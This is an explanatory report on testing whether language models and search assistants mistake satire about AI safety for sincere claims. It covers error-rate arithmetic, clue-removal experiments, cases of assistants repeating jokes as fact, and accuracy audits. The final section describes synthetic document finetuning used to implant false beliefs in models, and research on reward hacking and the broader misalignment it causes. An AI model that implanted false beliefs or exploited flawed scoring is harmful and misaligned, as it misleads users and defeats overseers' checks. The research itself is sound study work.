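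Most of the differences between an English essay about AI safety and these sentences should make the essay easier to judge. The hand-checked sentences average 21 words and contain no names. "Prompt, as always!" could be sincere or ironic depending on what came before it, which the model wasn't given. An essay of several thousand words gives the model many chances to detect something absurd, and it is in the language that most models handle best. But the benchmark covers ordinary news, where a model can judge fairly well what is normal, while satire about AI safety often imitates an argument that already sounds strange. The error rates for essays could be much lower than those in the table, but a tester would have to measure them.

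### When only a few texts are satire

If satire is rare, even a fairly low false positive rate can mean that many of the texts a model flags are sincere. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 texts about AI safety are satirical, and that a model has GPT-6 Luna's error rates. It catches 89.9% of the 50, or about 45. It also flags 48.5% of the 950 sincere texts, or about 461. Only 9% of the 506 texts it calls satire are satire. The model labels 534 of the 1,000 texts correctly, while a program that always answered "sincere" would label 950 correctly but catch no satire.

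In general, if a share *p* of the texts is satirical, the model catches a share *s* of the satire, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the sincere texts, then the share of its flags that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

GPT-5 mini has a lower false positive rate, but it would still flag 264 sincere texts along with about 34 of the 50 satirical ones, so only 11% of its flags would be right. A model that catches as much satire as Luna would need a false positive rate of about 4.7%, a tenth of Luna's, for half of its flags to be right, and about 0.5% for nine in ten to be right.

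The 5% figure is an assumption, since nobody seems to have counted how much writing about AI safety is satirical. The true share depends on where the texts come from, and would be higher on a forum on April 1 than in a collection of research papers. A test set with equal numbers of satirical and sincere texts hides the problem, because on such a set 65% of Luna's flags would be correct. Testers can still use a balanced set to measure *s* and *f*, then put the share of satire they expect in practice into the formula.

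The older detectors show that very low false positive rates are possible under easy conditions. In the German corpus, only 3% of the articles were satirical. The ordinary detector missed half of them, but 99% of its flags were right, with about five false positives among some 32,000 regular articles. It was trained on the same publishers and the same share of satire as it was tested on, advantages that a chatbot lacks when it reads an unfamiliar blog post.

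It also takes many sincere texts to show that a false positive rate is low. If a model labels 63 sincere texts and gets every one right, the tester can be about 95% confident that the model's false positive rate is below 4.7%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the tester would need about 600 sincere texts, all labelled correctly. A handful is therefore too few to show that a model is safe to use as a filter.

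### Explaining the joke

Asking a model to explain a text gives the tester more information than asking it for a label. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* tested four small open models on articles from The Onion and The Betoota Advocate. It also tested two larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 of the Betoota articles. Each model had to name the real person, event or habit the article was ridiculing, then explain how the satire worked. The models could search the web. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

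One prompt only asked for an explanation. The other used the idea of an unreliable narrator from literary theory. It told the model to treat the article's narrator as someone whose account the real author doesn't share, such as a naive reporter who doesn't notice anything wrong. The model then had to identify the type of narrator, state what the narrator presents and what the author believes, and explain the gap between the two. The second prompt raised the explanation scores of all four small models on both newspapers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 2.91 to 3.80 on The Onion.

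The literary theory probably didn't cause the higher scores. A control prompt with the same four steps, but no mention of narrators, scored even higher in seven of eight comparisons. Breaking the task into steps seems to help, although both structured prompts also produced longer answers, which the scoring model may have rated higher for their length. The type of narrator identified also depended more on the model than on the article. Llama called most narrators naive in both newspapers, while Mistral 7B called most of them madmen.

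The small models often explained the irony well but misidentified its target. About half of their answers got the lowest score for naming the target, often because they repeated the article's invented characters as fact. One article was about a woman who stops scrolling on her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. A model scored 5 out of 5 for explaining the irony, but it also said the fictional woman had an Instagram following and a career in recruitment. A model could likewise explain that a parody mocks the number of AI safety centres and then describe the fake centre's founder as a real researcher.

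GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol did much better. With the narrator prompt, they scored 4.14 and 4.54 for the target, and both scored 5.00 for the explanation. This is encouraging for whole English articles, but both prompts told the models that they were analysing satire. The study therefore shows that strong models can explain satire once they know it is satire, but it doesn't measure how often they would recognise it without being told.

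The scores are also approximate. When three of the researchers rated 50 of Llama's answers themselves, they agreed well with one another about the target (a coefficient of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the quality of the explanation (0.36). For AI safety texts, a tester could rely less on general ratings and more on checkable questions, such as whether the author thinks superintelligence is impossible.

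The tester should start with a neutral question, such as "What does the author of this text believe, and how do you know?", because mentioning satire first may make the model more likely to find it. The tester can then ask for a label, with "mixed" and "can't tell" among the choices, and for the probability that the author means each important claim. These probabilities let the tester measure how both error rates change with the threshold for calling something satire.

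### How often people get it wrong

People make mistakes about satire too, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for the same texts. In a 2021 experiment on whole Romanian news articles, human readers labelled 87% correctly. Two neural models, tested on publishers they had not seen in training, scored below 73%. Chhetri and colleagues report that people correctly labelled 84% of a set of American political stories that were either satire or fake news. Human error rates of 13% to 16% on ordinary news suggest that perfect accuracy is unrealistic for satire about AI safety, where one knowledgeable reader mistook the parody alignment centre for a real one.

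An accuracy of 87% would not be enough to filter rare satire either. If readers misjudged 13% of satirical texts and 13% of sincere ones, and 5% of all texts were satirical, only about a quarter of the texts they flagged as satire would be satirical. In practice people would probably do better, because they know that most of what they read is sincere and adjust for it.

People also find it harder to say how satirical something is than whether it is satire. Reddy, Biradar and Saumya (2025), in *Deceptive Humor*, had ChatGPT-4o write humorous comments based on false claims and rate their satire as low, moderate or high. Five people rated 900 of the comments. Cohen's kappa between the human and machine ratings was 0.36 overall and 0.45 in English. A version of kappa that penalises a disagreement between "low" and "high" more than one between neighbouring levels was 0.43 overall and 0.55 in English.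 Testers probably shouldn't ask for degrees of satire unless they need them.

A test set with few satirical texts creates another problem for human baselines. Annotators for the Romanian benchmark judged whether each mixed sentence had kept its original status as satire or regular news. They agreed 85% of the time, but nearly all the answers were "yes". Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was only 0.18. The same can happen if 95% of the texts are sincere. Testers can avoid this by measuring human agreement on a set with similar numbers of satirical and sincere texts.

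### Removing the clues and restoring them

A model that correctly labels a text as satire may have understood the joke, or it may have relied on the website or the date. To find out which, a tester can show the model only the text, then restore the surrounding clues one at a time.

| Clue | How it helps | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The Onion publishes satire. | Forums publish jokes and research side by side. |
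| Date | Many spoofs appear on April 1. | Sincere texts appear then too, and people repost jokes later. |
| Tags | A humour tag states the intent. | Authors or moderators may add it late or leave it off. |
| Author | A known humorist is probably joking. | Researchers write both jokes and papers. |
| Comments | Readers may point out the joke. | Readers may play along. |

The procedure is as follows.

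1. Give the model only the body of the text. Remove web addresses, dates and notes such as "happy April 1st", and keep a record of each removal.
2. Restore one clue, record the answer, and take the clue away again before restoring the next one.
3. Restore all the clues together, since some work only in combination. A date of April 1 says more about a forum post than about a court judgment.
4. Starting from the full version, remove one clue at a time. If the answer doesn't change when the date disappears, the other clues were enough.
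5. Replace a true clue with a false one, for example by giving a sincere essay the date April 1 and a parody the date October 12.

The tester should send each request in a new conversation, so that earlier versions of the text can't affect the answer. The tester should also repeat each request, because models can give different answers to the same question. In the Romanian benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot score on the mixed sentences had a standard deviation of 15 points over three runs, partly because the model often didn't follow the required answer format. Answers in the wrong format should be recorded separately. The benchmark counted them as mistakes, which may have made some models look worse at recognising satire than they were.

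The sincere texts matter as much as the parodies. Suppose that restoring the date raises the share of parodies a model labels correctly from 60% to 90%. If the model also starts to mislabel an additional 30% of the sincere texts from April 1, it has only become more likely to label anything with that date as satire, and is no better at telling the two apart. The swap in step 5 is an even clearer test because it changes only the date.

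Because each text appears with and without the clue, the tester can compare the answers in pairs. Suppose that, among 100 texts, adding the website corrects 12 wrong labels and makes 3 right ones wrong. The other 85 labels don't change, so they aren't evidence about whether the clue helps or hurts. If the clue made no difference, the 15 changes should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. A tester who tries many clues should expect a few such results by chance and should check the interesting ones on new texts.

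A tester who replaces the names in a parody with ordinary ones should also show the changed version to human readers. If they also stop seeing the joke, the model's failure doesn't count against it.

A model that remembers a famous parody doesn't need clues to recognise it as satire, so the tester can ask the model afterwards to name the author and source. Correct answers when the model was given only the text suggest that it remembers the parody, and the tester should report those results separately. A false date may also not mislead a model that remembers the real one.

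### Texts dated April 1

The date is a clue about a whole text, but some texts mix jokes with sincere statements. Of the seven statements from "Death With Dignity" in the earlier table, two are jokes and five are sincere. A model that classified everything from April 1 as a joke would get two right, while one that ignored the date and classified everything as sincere would get five right. The second model's errors would include accepting as true that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had announced a new strategy.

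The date should therefore prompt a closer reading without deciding the answer. For a mixed text, the tester can ask about each statement with and without the date. Ideally, adding the date raises the probability that the model calls the two joking statements jokes and doesn't change it for the other five. If the probability rises by the same amount for all seven, the model is applying the date to the whole text.

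Having a weak model sort the statements first may make the results worse. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, the study of The Onion and The Betoota Advocate, a small model marked each sentence as real or exaggerated before other models explained the article. With these labels, the explaining models were worse at naming the real target in 14 of 16 comparisons. The paper suggests that the label "exaggerated" discouraged them from using real events mentioned in the labelled sentences. Models could overlook sincere claims in an April 1 post in the same way.

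The date is less precise than it looks. Because of time zones, it is April 1 somewhere on Earth for 50 hours. A post published in California on the evening of April 1 can carry the date April 2 if the website records times in UTC, the international standard time.

It would help testers to know what share of EA Forum posts on April 1 are jokes, but they will have to read the posts and count. A spoof about an annual spike in false claims on the forum appears to give the share as between 57% and 73%, based on eight years of data, and these percentages are not evidence. Its author regrets having missed March 31, and a later edit reports that the classifier has flagged the post itself. The replies don't help a literal-minded reader, since one of them blames companies' quarterly limits on false claims. The spoof is right that people post jokes on the forum on April 1 and that time zones stretch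 the day beyond 24 hours.

### Real events after the training cutoff

Without a search tool, a model has no record of events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A surprising event that happened after that date looks much the same as one a satirist invented, so a model that relies on its memory to check facts may call both satire.

No study seems to have measured how often this happens. The closest support comes from *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, which notes that satirical articles refer to recent and local events that may be missing from training data. One Betoota article described Canada as a struggling outsider that had finally won a gold medal at the Winter Olympics. The joke is that Canada is one of the strongest winter sports nations, but the medal was real, won by the skier Mikaël Kingsbury in 2026. A model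 with an earlier training cutoff could identify the description of Canada as absurd, but its training data couldn't show whether the medal was real.

This problem is especially likely in AI safety because the field changes quickly. A model may rate the name of a new system, a new law or a lab's change of policy as implausible just because it conflicts with what was true during training. A model that has learned to allow for surprising news after its cutoff might make the opposite error and accept a spoof product launch as real.

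A tester can measure the effect with sincere reports of events from before and after the cutoff, chosen so that human readers find them about equally strange. A rise in false positives on the later reports suggests that the cutoff matters, but those reports might just be harder. To check, the tester can give the same reports to a newer model whose training data should cover both groups of events. Suppose the older model's false positives rise from 10% to 30%, while the newer model's rise from 10% to 12%. The cutoff then accounts for roughly 18 of the 20 points, provided that the two models are otherwise similar. Developers don't always publish exact cutoffs, so it is safer to leave out events from the months around the cutoff.

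The tester can then try two remedies on the same reports. One is to state today's date in the prompt and remind the model that it may not know about recent events. The other is to let the model search. A model may not search even when it can, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mostly explained the Betoota articles without searching, so the tester should record whether each model searched, what it found and whether its label changed.

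When a text describes an unfamiliar event, a reasonable answer treats whether the event happened and whether the author was sincere as separate questions. The model can answer that it has no record of the event, that the text reads like an ordinary news report, and that it would need a second source to be sure. Scoring this as a failure would encourage guessing, so the test should count "can't tell" separately from mistaking satire for a sincere claim and mistaking a sincere claim for satire.

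## Testing whether search assistants repeat parody as fact

Search can settle a question that a model's training data leaves open, but the results may include the joke itself. Several search assistants (chatbots and search engines that answer from retrieved web pages) have presented jokes as fact. None of the documented jokes was about what AI safety researchers believe, but these cases show which signs of a joke can be lost between the page and the answer. They can't show how often this happens, because people share screenshots of ridiculous answers and not of sensible ones.

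### Questions that only a joke answers

The best-known case dates from May 2024, shortly after Google started showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are machine-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results. When someone asked how many rocks to eat, the Overview recommended at least one small rock a day, repeating advice from an article in The Onion.

Google blamed a data void, a lack of serious pages about a question that hardly anyone had searched for before. A geology software company had also republished the satire on its website, and the Overview linked to that copy. Most readers know that The Onion publishes jokes, but a statement about rocks looks normal on a geology site.

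Google built AI Overviews to show only information that top search results support, and the rock answer met that standard. An automatic check that compares each sentence of an answer with the page it links to would have passed the rock answer. For satire, a tester also has to check whether the page's author meant the sentence sincerely.

Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and humour in Overviews and attempts to detect nonsensical questions. It also relied less on posts by ordinary users, because forum jokes had led Overviews to advise sticking cheese to pizza with glue. Google reported that Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material and doesn't measure how often Overviews repeated satire as fact.

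The two mathematics jokes from 2025 also fell into data voids. Marcus describes the one by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who invented a "Dubnovy-Blazen problem" in graph theory. The name is roughly Czech for "April fool", which gave the joke away to anyone who could read it, but it also meant that no serious page about the problem existed.

Very few pages connect a pope with Ramsey theory, as the joke about Pope Leo's thesis did. According to *Is Satire Dangerous in the AI-Age?*, the blogger, Bill Gasarch, admitted in a comment under his post that the title was false, apparently before the reader tried Gemini. The correction was on the same page as the joke, but a search system may skip comments or rank them lower. Gasarch later deleted the false titles from the post.

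In AI safety, data voids are most likely where a parody coins a name or invents an event. Thousands of serious pages discuss whether AI systems might deceive their makers, so one joke on that subject is a small fraction of what a search assistant could find. But an assistant asked about the fellowship programme of the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers has few possible sources apart from the centre's own website.

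### Labels that get lost in copying

Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life in Wales, published a story on April 1, 2020 claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number and a resident's quote. According to BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but the next day he found that a larger national news site had copied it without his permission, and he couldn't get the copy removed.

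Five years later, Black searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran "reportedly" had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. An article on a website for learner drivers, listed below it, made the same claim. The claim had spread from Black's labelled page to pages without the label. A system that counts sources may treat those pages as independent confirmation, although they all go back to Black's joke. The word "reportedly" doesn't help much, since it suggests that a journalist had found this out.

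Google had announced its limits on satire the year before, but they evidently didn't block this story. A filter that recognises satirical websites would have been unlikely to catch it, because Cwmbran Life publishes real news the rest of the year and the learner driver site isn't satirical.

An assistant can also drop the satire label itself. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to all four assistants in its own language, and its journalists rated the answers. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, Gemini based much of its answer on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. It quoted a lewd joke about Musk's right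 arm as if it were testimony, and added words to another quotation from the segment.

Gemini named the programme but didn't mention that it was comedy. Its link led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information in the answer. Radio France's name made the answer more misleading because the broadcaster is usually reliable. The wording of the request may also have contributed to the error, since the broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible.

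Musk's gesture was real, but Gemini used a comedian's description as evidence of what the gesture meant. Satire about AI safety could cause the same kind of error, because much of it exaggerates things that people in the field have said or done. An assistant might correctly report a resignation from an AI company but explain it with a motive that a satirist made up.

A civic technology directory lists the satirical *Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers* without marking it as satire. The entry gives the organisation type as "Grassroots / Indie project", the status as "Active" and the founding year as 2025, and it includes a form for contacting the centre. A person who read the centre's description of itself there would probably get suspicious, but an assistant compiling a list of AI safety organisations might take only the name, type and status, which all look ordinary. There is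 no record of an assistant doing this, but the entry is a good page to include in a test.

### Jokes that gather citations

An invented disease, bixonimania, gained what looked even more like independent confirmation. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information reaches language models. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewers had checked) about the disease, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. The team meant the papers as an experiment, not satire, but filled them with the kind of clues that parodists use.

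The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the university and its city didn't exist, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section stated that the entire paper was made up.

Chatbots still presented bixonimania as a real disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays the findings of an April 2026 report in Nature. In April 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. In Osmanovic Thunström's own conversations, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis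 and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned her screen.

Osmanovic Thunström describes the claim as reaching the models mainly through training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. As with the Pope's thesis, the dates suggest that the earliest answers more likely came from retrieval, since the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and Copilot was repeating the claim within about six weeks.

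Then a medical journal published an article that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the disease look more real to the models. That is plausible, but nobody measured the effect, and the citation can't explain the answers from April 2024, which came before it. The journal retracted the article on March 30, 2026. In *Retraction*, the notice for Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), the editors said they retracted it because three references were irrelevant, including one to "a fictitious disease". Banchhor and colleagues disagreed with the decision.

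A citation gives a text's author, title and year, but almost none of the evidence that the text is a joke, such as a mention of the Starship Enterprise. Parody papers about AI safety could lose that evidence in the same way. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* has the form of a normal paper, and an author could cite it as a joke or without having read it.

Several assistants started giving corrected answers about bixonimania after Nature's report. That helps patients, but the disease is now almost useless as a test because any search for it turns up articles explaining the experiment. The same is true of the rocks and roundabouts examples, so testers should use these cases to design new test items rather than reuse them.

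### How assistants do in current audits

No large audit has reported how often assistants mistake satire for fact, so the best available figures cover errors of every kind, of which the Radio France answer is one example. The journalists in the EBU study evaluated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The assistants were improving, though. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in the first round to 37%.

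The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full EBU dataset, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the earlier BBC round. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports a larger drop as chatbots adopted web search, from 31% of questions left unanswered in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim almost doubled, to 35%. The drop in refusals matters for satire because the best answer in a data void is often that there is no reliable information.

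In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign governments. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still most of the time. NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, using 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The difference between chatbots and search summaries matters here because the rock and roundabout answers both came from search summaries.

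Other audits from 2026 are less encouraging. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online. They did so both before and after Full Fact published articles on those claims, so publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that an assistant will find or use it.

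For its newer benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the models repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions about British public life, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and a few gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A single correct answer about a parody is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will answer correctly the next day.

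The audits used different questions and standards, so their percentages don't form a trend. They do suggest that assistants now handle well-known falsehoods better than obscure ones. Journalists and governments quickly rebut a false story about a bombed monastery, which gives an assistant plenty of reliable pages to find, but hardly anyone rebuts a joke about AI alignment centres. The good results on propaganda may therefore not carry over to satire about AI safety.

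### A retrieval test for AI safety

A tester can measure the problem by asking the assistant the same questions under four conditions that differ only in the pages it receives. The table uses the question "What do fellows at the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers do?"

| Condition | Pages | A good answer | What a bad answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pages | None, with search switched off | The model doesn't know of such fellows, or knows that the centre is a parody. | The model learned the joke in training, or accepts whatever a question assumes. |
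| Sincere pages | Pages from real AI safety organisations | The pages don't mention this centre, though real fellowships exist. | The model attaches real facts to an invented organisation. |
| Satire alone | The parody website | The site appears to be satire, and anyone becomes a fellow by commenting on LinkedIn. | The model repeats what it retrieves without asking whether the author means it. |
| Satire plus a correction | The parody website and The Verge's article about it | The centre is a parody, as The Verge reported. | The model can't use a correction even when it has one. |

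When a text mixes satire with sincere claims, the assistant should accept some of the page and reject the rest. For example, the question could be whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has given up on reducing the risk from AI. The satire condition would use the "Death With Dignity" post, and the correction would be the comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. A good answer would be that the institute had not given up, although much of its research leadership was very pessimistic.

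The test could run as follows.

1. Write the questions in three forms. A neutral question asks what researchers think about a subject, a leading question assumes that the joke is true, and an indirect question describes the subject without naming it, as the questions about discoloured eyelids did.
2. Save copies of the pages and supply them through a search tool that the tester controls. Live search results change from day to day, and different assistants would find different pages.
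3. Keep the number and length of the pages similar across the three conditions that have pages, if necessary by adding unrelated ones. Otherwise, the correction might seem to help only because it makes the joke a smaller part of what the model reads.
4. Change the order of the pages between runs, since a model may give more weight to whatever comes first.
5. Mix in questions about real but strange-sounding positions. A correction that makes the model distrust every page would reduce one error and increase the opposite one.
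6. Save the full answer, the links and a record of which pages the model opened.

New parodies should stay off the public web, and a controlled search tool makes publishing them unnecessary. Bixonimania ended up in a medical journal even though its creator had consulted physicians and patients about how to limit the harm.

Suppose the uptake rate, the share of answers that repeat the joke as fact, is 2% with no pages, 1% with sincere pages, 40% with satire alone and 10% with satire plus a correction. Satire adds 38 percentage points compared with no pages, and the correction removes 30 of them, or about 79%. If the rate were already 35% with no pages, search would explain little of the repetition, and the tester should examine the model's training or the wording of the questions.

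Adding new questions is better than repeating the same ones, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If the tester asks each question *m* times and the correlation between answers to the same question is *ρ*, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 40 questions asked five times each and a correlation of 0.6, the 200 answers give only about as much information as 59 independent ones (200 / 3.4). Asking 200 different questions once each would take the same number of queries and give a much more precise estimate, though a few repeats still help measure how consistent the assistant is.

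Small changes to the satire condition can separate the causes behind the documented cases:

- To measure label loss, replace the original page with a copy from a site that isn't satirical.
- To see whether repetition looks like confirmation, add two or three pages that all repeat the same joke.
- To imitate bixonimania, add a serious-looking paper that cites the joke.
- To learn where a correction works, move it from the headline to the last line, then to a comment, then to a separate page.

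These results still don't give the error rate that users would see, because that also depends on how often a search finds the satire. If a share *r* of searches returns the satirical page, the model repeats the joke in a share *a* of those cases, and it repeats the joke in a share *b* of the others, then the overall uptake rate is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

If *a* is 40% and *b* is 1%, the same model has an overall rate of about 1.8% on a popular question where only 2% of searches return the joke, and about 36% in a data void where 90% do. The controlled test gives *a* and *b*, but to estimate *r*, the tester has to put the questions to the live product, preferably on several days. The tester should record the answers directly rather than collect them from social media, since Google reported that many of the screenshots circulating in 2024 were fakes.

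### Whether authors should label jokes for machines

The argument against labels is that they spoil the joke. In the comments on his post, Gasarch cites a satirical article claiming that Donald Trump wanted to annex the Vatican. He believed it until the last paragraph, and he thinks the article works only if readers believe it too. Another commenter asked why people should change how they write "for something this stupid". On this view, the company that built the assistant is responsible for the mistake, and thousands of writers shouldn't have to work around it.

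The argument for labels is that some readers never see the original page. Regular readers of a forum know its habits and can enjoy being fooled briefly, but someone who asks an assistant a question gets the claim without that context and hasn't agreed to take part in a joke. One commenter especially wanted tags on jokes by publishers who usually tell the truth, which describes LessWrong and the EA Forum well. Labels would help people as well as assistants. Two students included an earlier hoax by Gasarch about the history of Ramsey theory in their theses. Marcus drew attention to the date at the end of his April Fools' post about GPT-5, but at least a dozen people still believed it.

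The documented cases suggest that labels often fail. Black added a label within hours, and the bixonimania paper contained a plain admission that it was made up. But nobody counts the labelled jokes that assistants handled correctly, so these cases can't show that labels are useless. Tests that put the label in different places would better show how well labels work.

Authors can also label a joke without spoiling it much. They can add the label a day or two later, after most of the intended readers have seen the joke, though the joke about the Dubnovy-Blazen problem reached Google's AI within days. They can also put the label in the page's code, where readers won't see it. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines, has a "SatiricalArticle" category for this purpose. The label would help only if assistants read it, and a site that copied the text would probably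 omit it.

Developers could instead filter satire out of search results, as Google partly did, but this has drawbacks. A user who has heard that every AI centre is about to merge into one needs an assistant that can find the parody and recognise it. If the filter has removed the page, the assistant can only say that it found nothing. A filter with many false positives would also hide sincere warnings about AI.

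Developers should probably bear most of the responsibility. Authors can't label the copies of their jokes on other people's websites, and many old jokes have no one left to maintain them. Asking authors for a late or hidden label is still reasonable, since such a label hardly affects the joke. Doing nothing also harms satire, because Black has decided never to publish another fake story.

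## Testing whether training on parody changes what a model believes

When a search assistant repeats a joke, a tester can usually find the page it came from, but training leaves no such record. Even the invented disease bixonimania probably first reached chatbots through retrieval, and nobody seems to have traced a false statement about AI safety researchers to a parody in a model's training data. To find out whether parody in training data can cause such a statement, researchers can train a model on texts they have chosen and compare its answers with those of a model not trained on them.

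In this kind of research, researchers say a model "believes" a claim if it answers questions and carries out tasks as though the claim were true.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has five steps.

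1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type and write them. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, the word fragments that models process.
3. Have a model criticise and revise the documents so that they support the claim clearly and don't contradict the description.
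4. Put the same short marker at the start of each document, and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Both precautions make the model less likely to bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.
5. Train the model to predict the next token of each text, as in its original training, but without training it to produce the marker.

Generating 40,000 documents for a claim cost about $80, and the model usually came to believe the claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 of them. Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents when the model was asked about the claim directly, but varied documents made it much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

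Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four levels of plausibility.

| Level | Example of a false claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | Nothing in its training data contradicts the claim. |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. | Its training data contradicts the claim, but the event could easily have happened. |
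| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | The claim sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge. |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | The claim conflicts with basic science. |

### How researchers measure belief depth

Belief depth is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues measured it through generality, robustness and internal representation.

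Generality is whether the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth. The finetuned models usually applied the false claim, though less reliably when the claim was egregious. A technique that edits the parameters thought to store a fact mostly failed to make models apply the claim in this way.

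A belief is robust if it survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most finetuned beliefs survived, apart from some egregious ones. More reasoning didn't do much to correct the beliefs either. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, rarely changed its position partway through, even when told to look for contradictions. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F.

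The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. On most finetuned models, the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to identify the false ones. The probes identified most of these, but missed every false claim about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The model may still believe a claim that a probe identifies as false, because the probe may be responding to something else, such as the unusually frequent words of surprise in the synthetic documents.

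A model can pass behavioural tests for a belief that has little effect on what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to hack in training can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A training prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this, and Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even in a debate. But when they then trained it to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

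The same method did work for an association that the model didn't already have. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model trained on these documents and then learned to hack, it used consequence-based moral reasoning much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents add new associations more reliably than they override old ones, though the study tested only one model and one set of coding tasks.

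For parody, this suggests that a model would come to believe in an invented research centre much more firmly than in an invented opinion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, because the centre is new to the model, while the opinion competes with everything it has already read by and about him. A tester who only asks the model what it thinks might get the same result for both despite this difference.

### What happens when the documents carry a warning

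Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model would ignore false documents if they were clearly marked as false. This is the closest existing evidence on labelled satire. One warning, placed at the top of every document, stated that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The longest summarised the false claim and pointed out which parts were wrong.

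All three warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings, since it easily identified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. It either didn't use that ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway. Even without warnings, the original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

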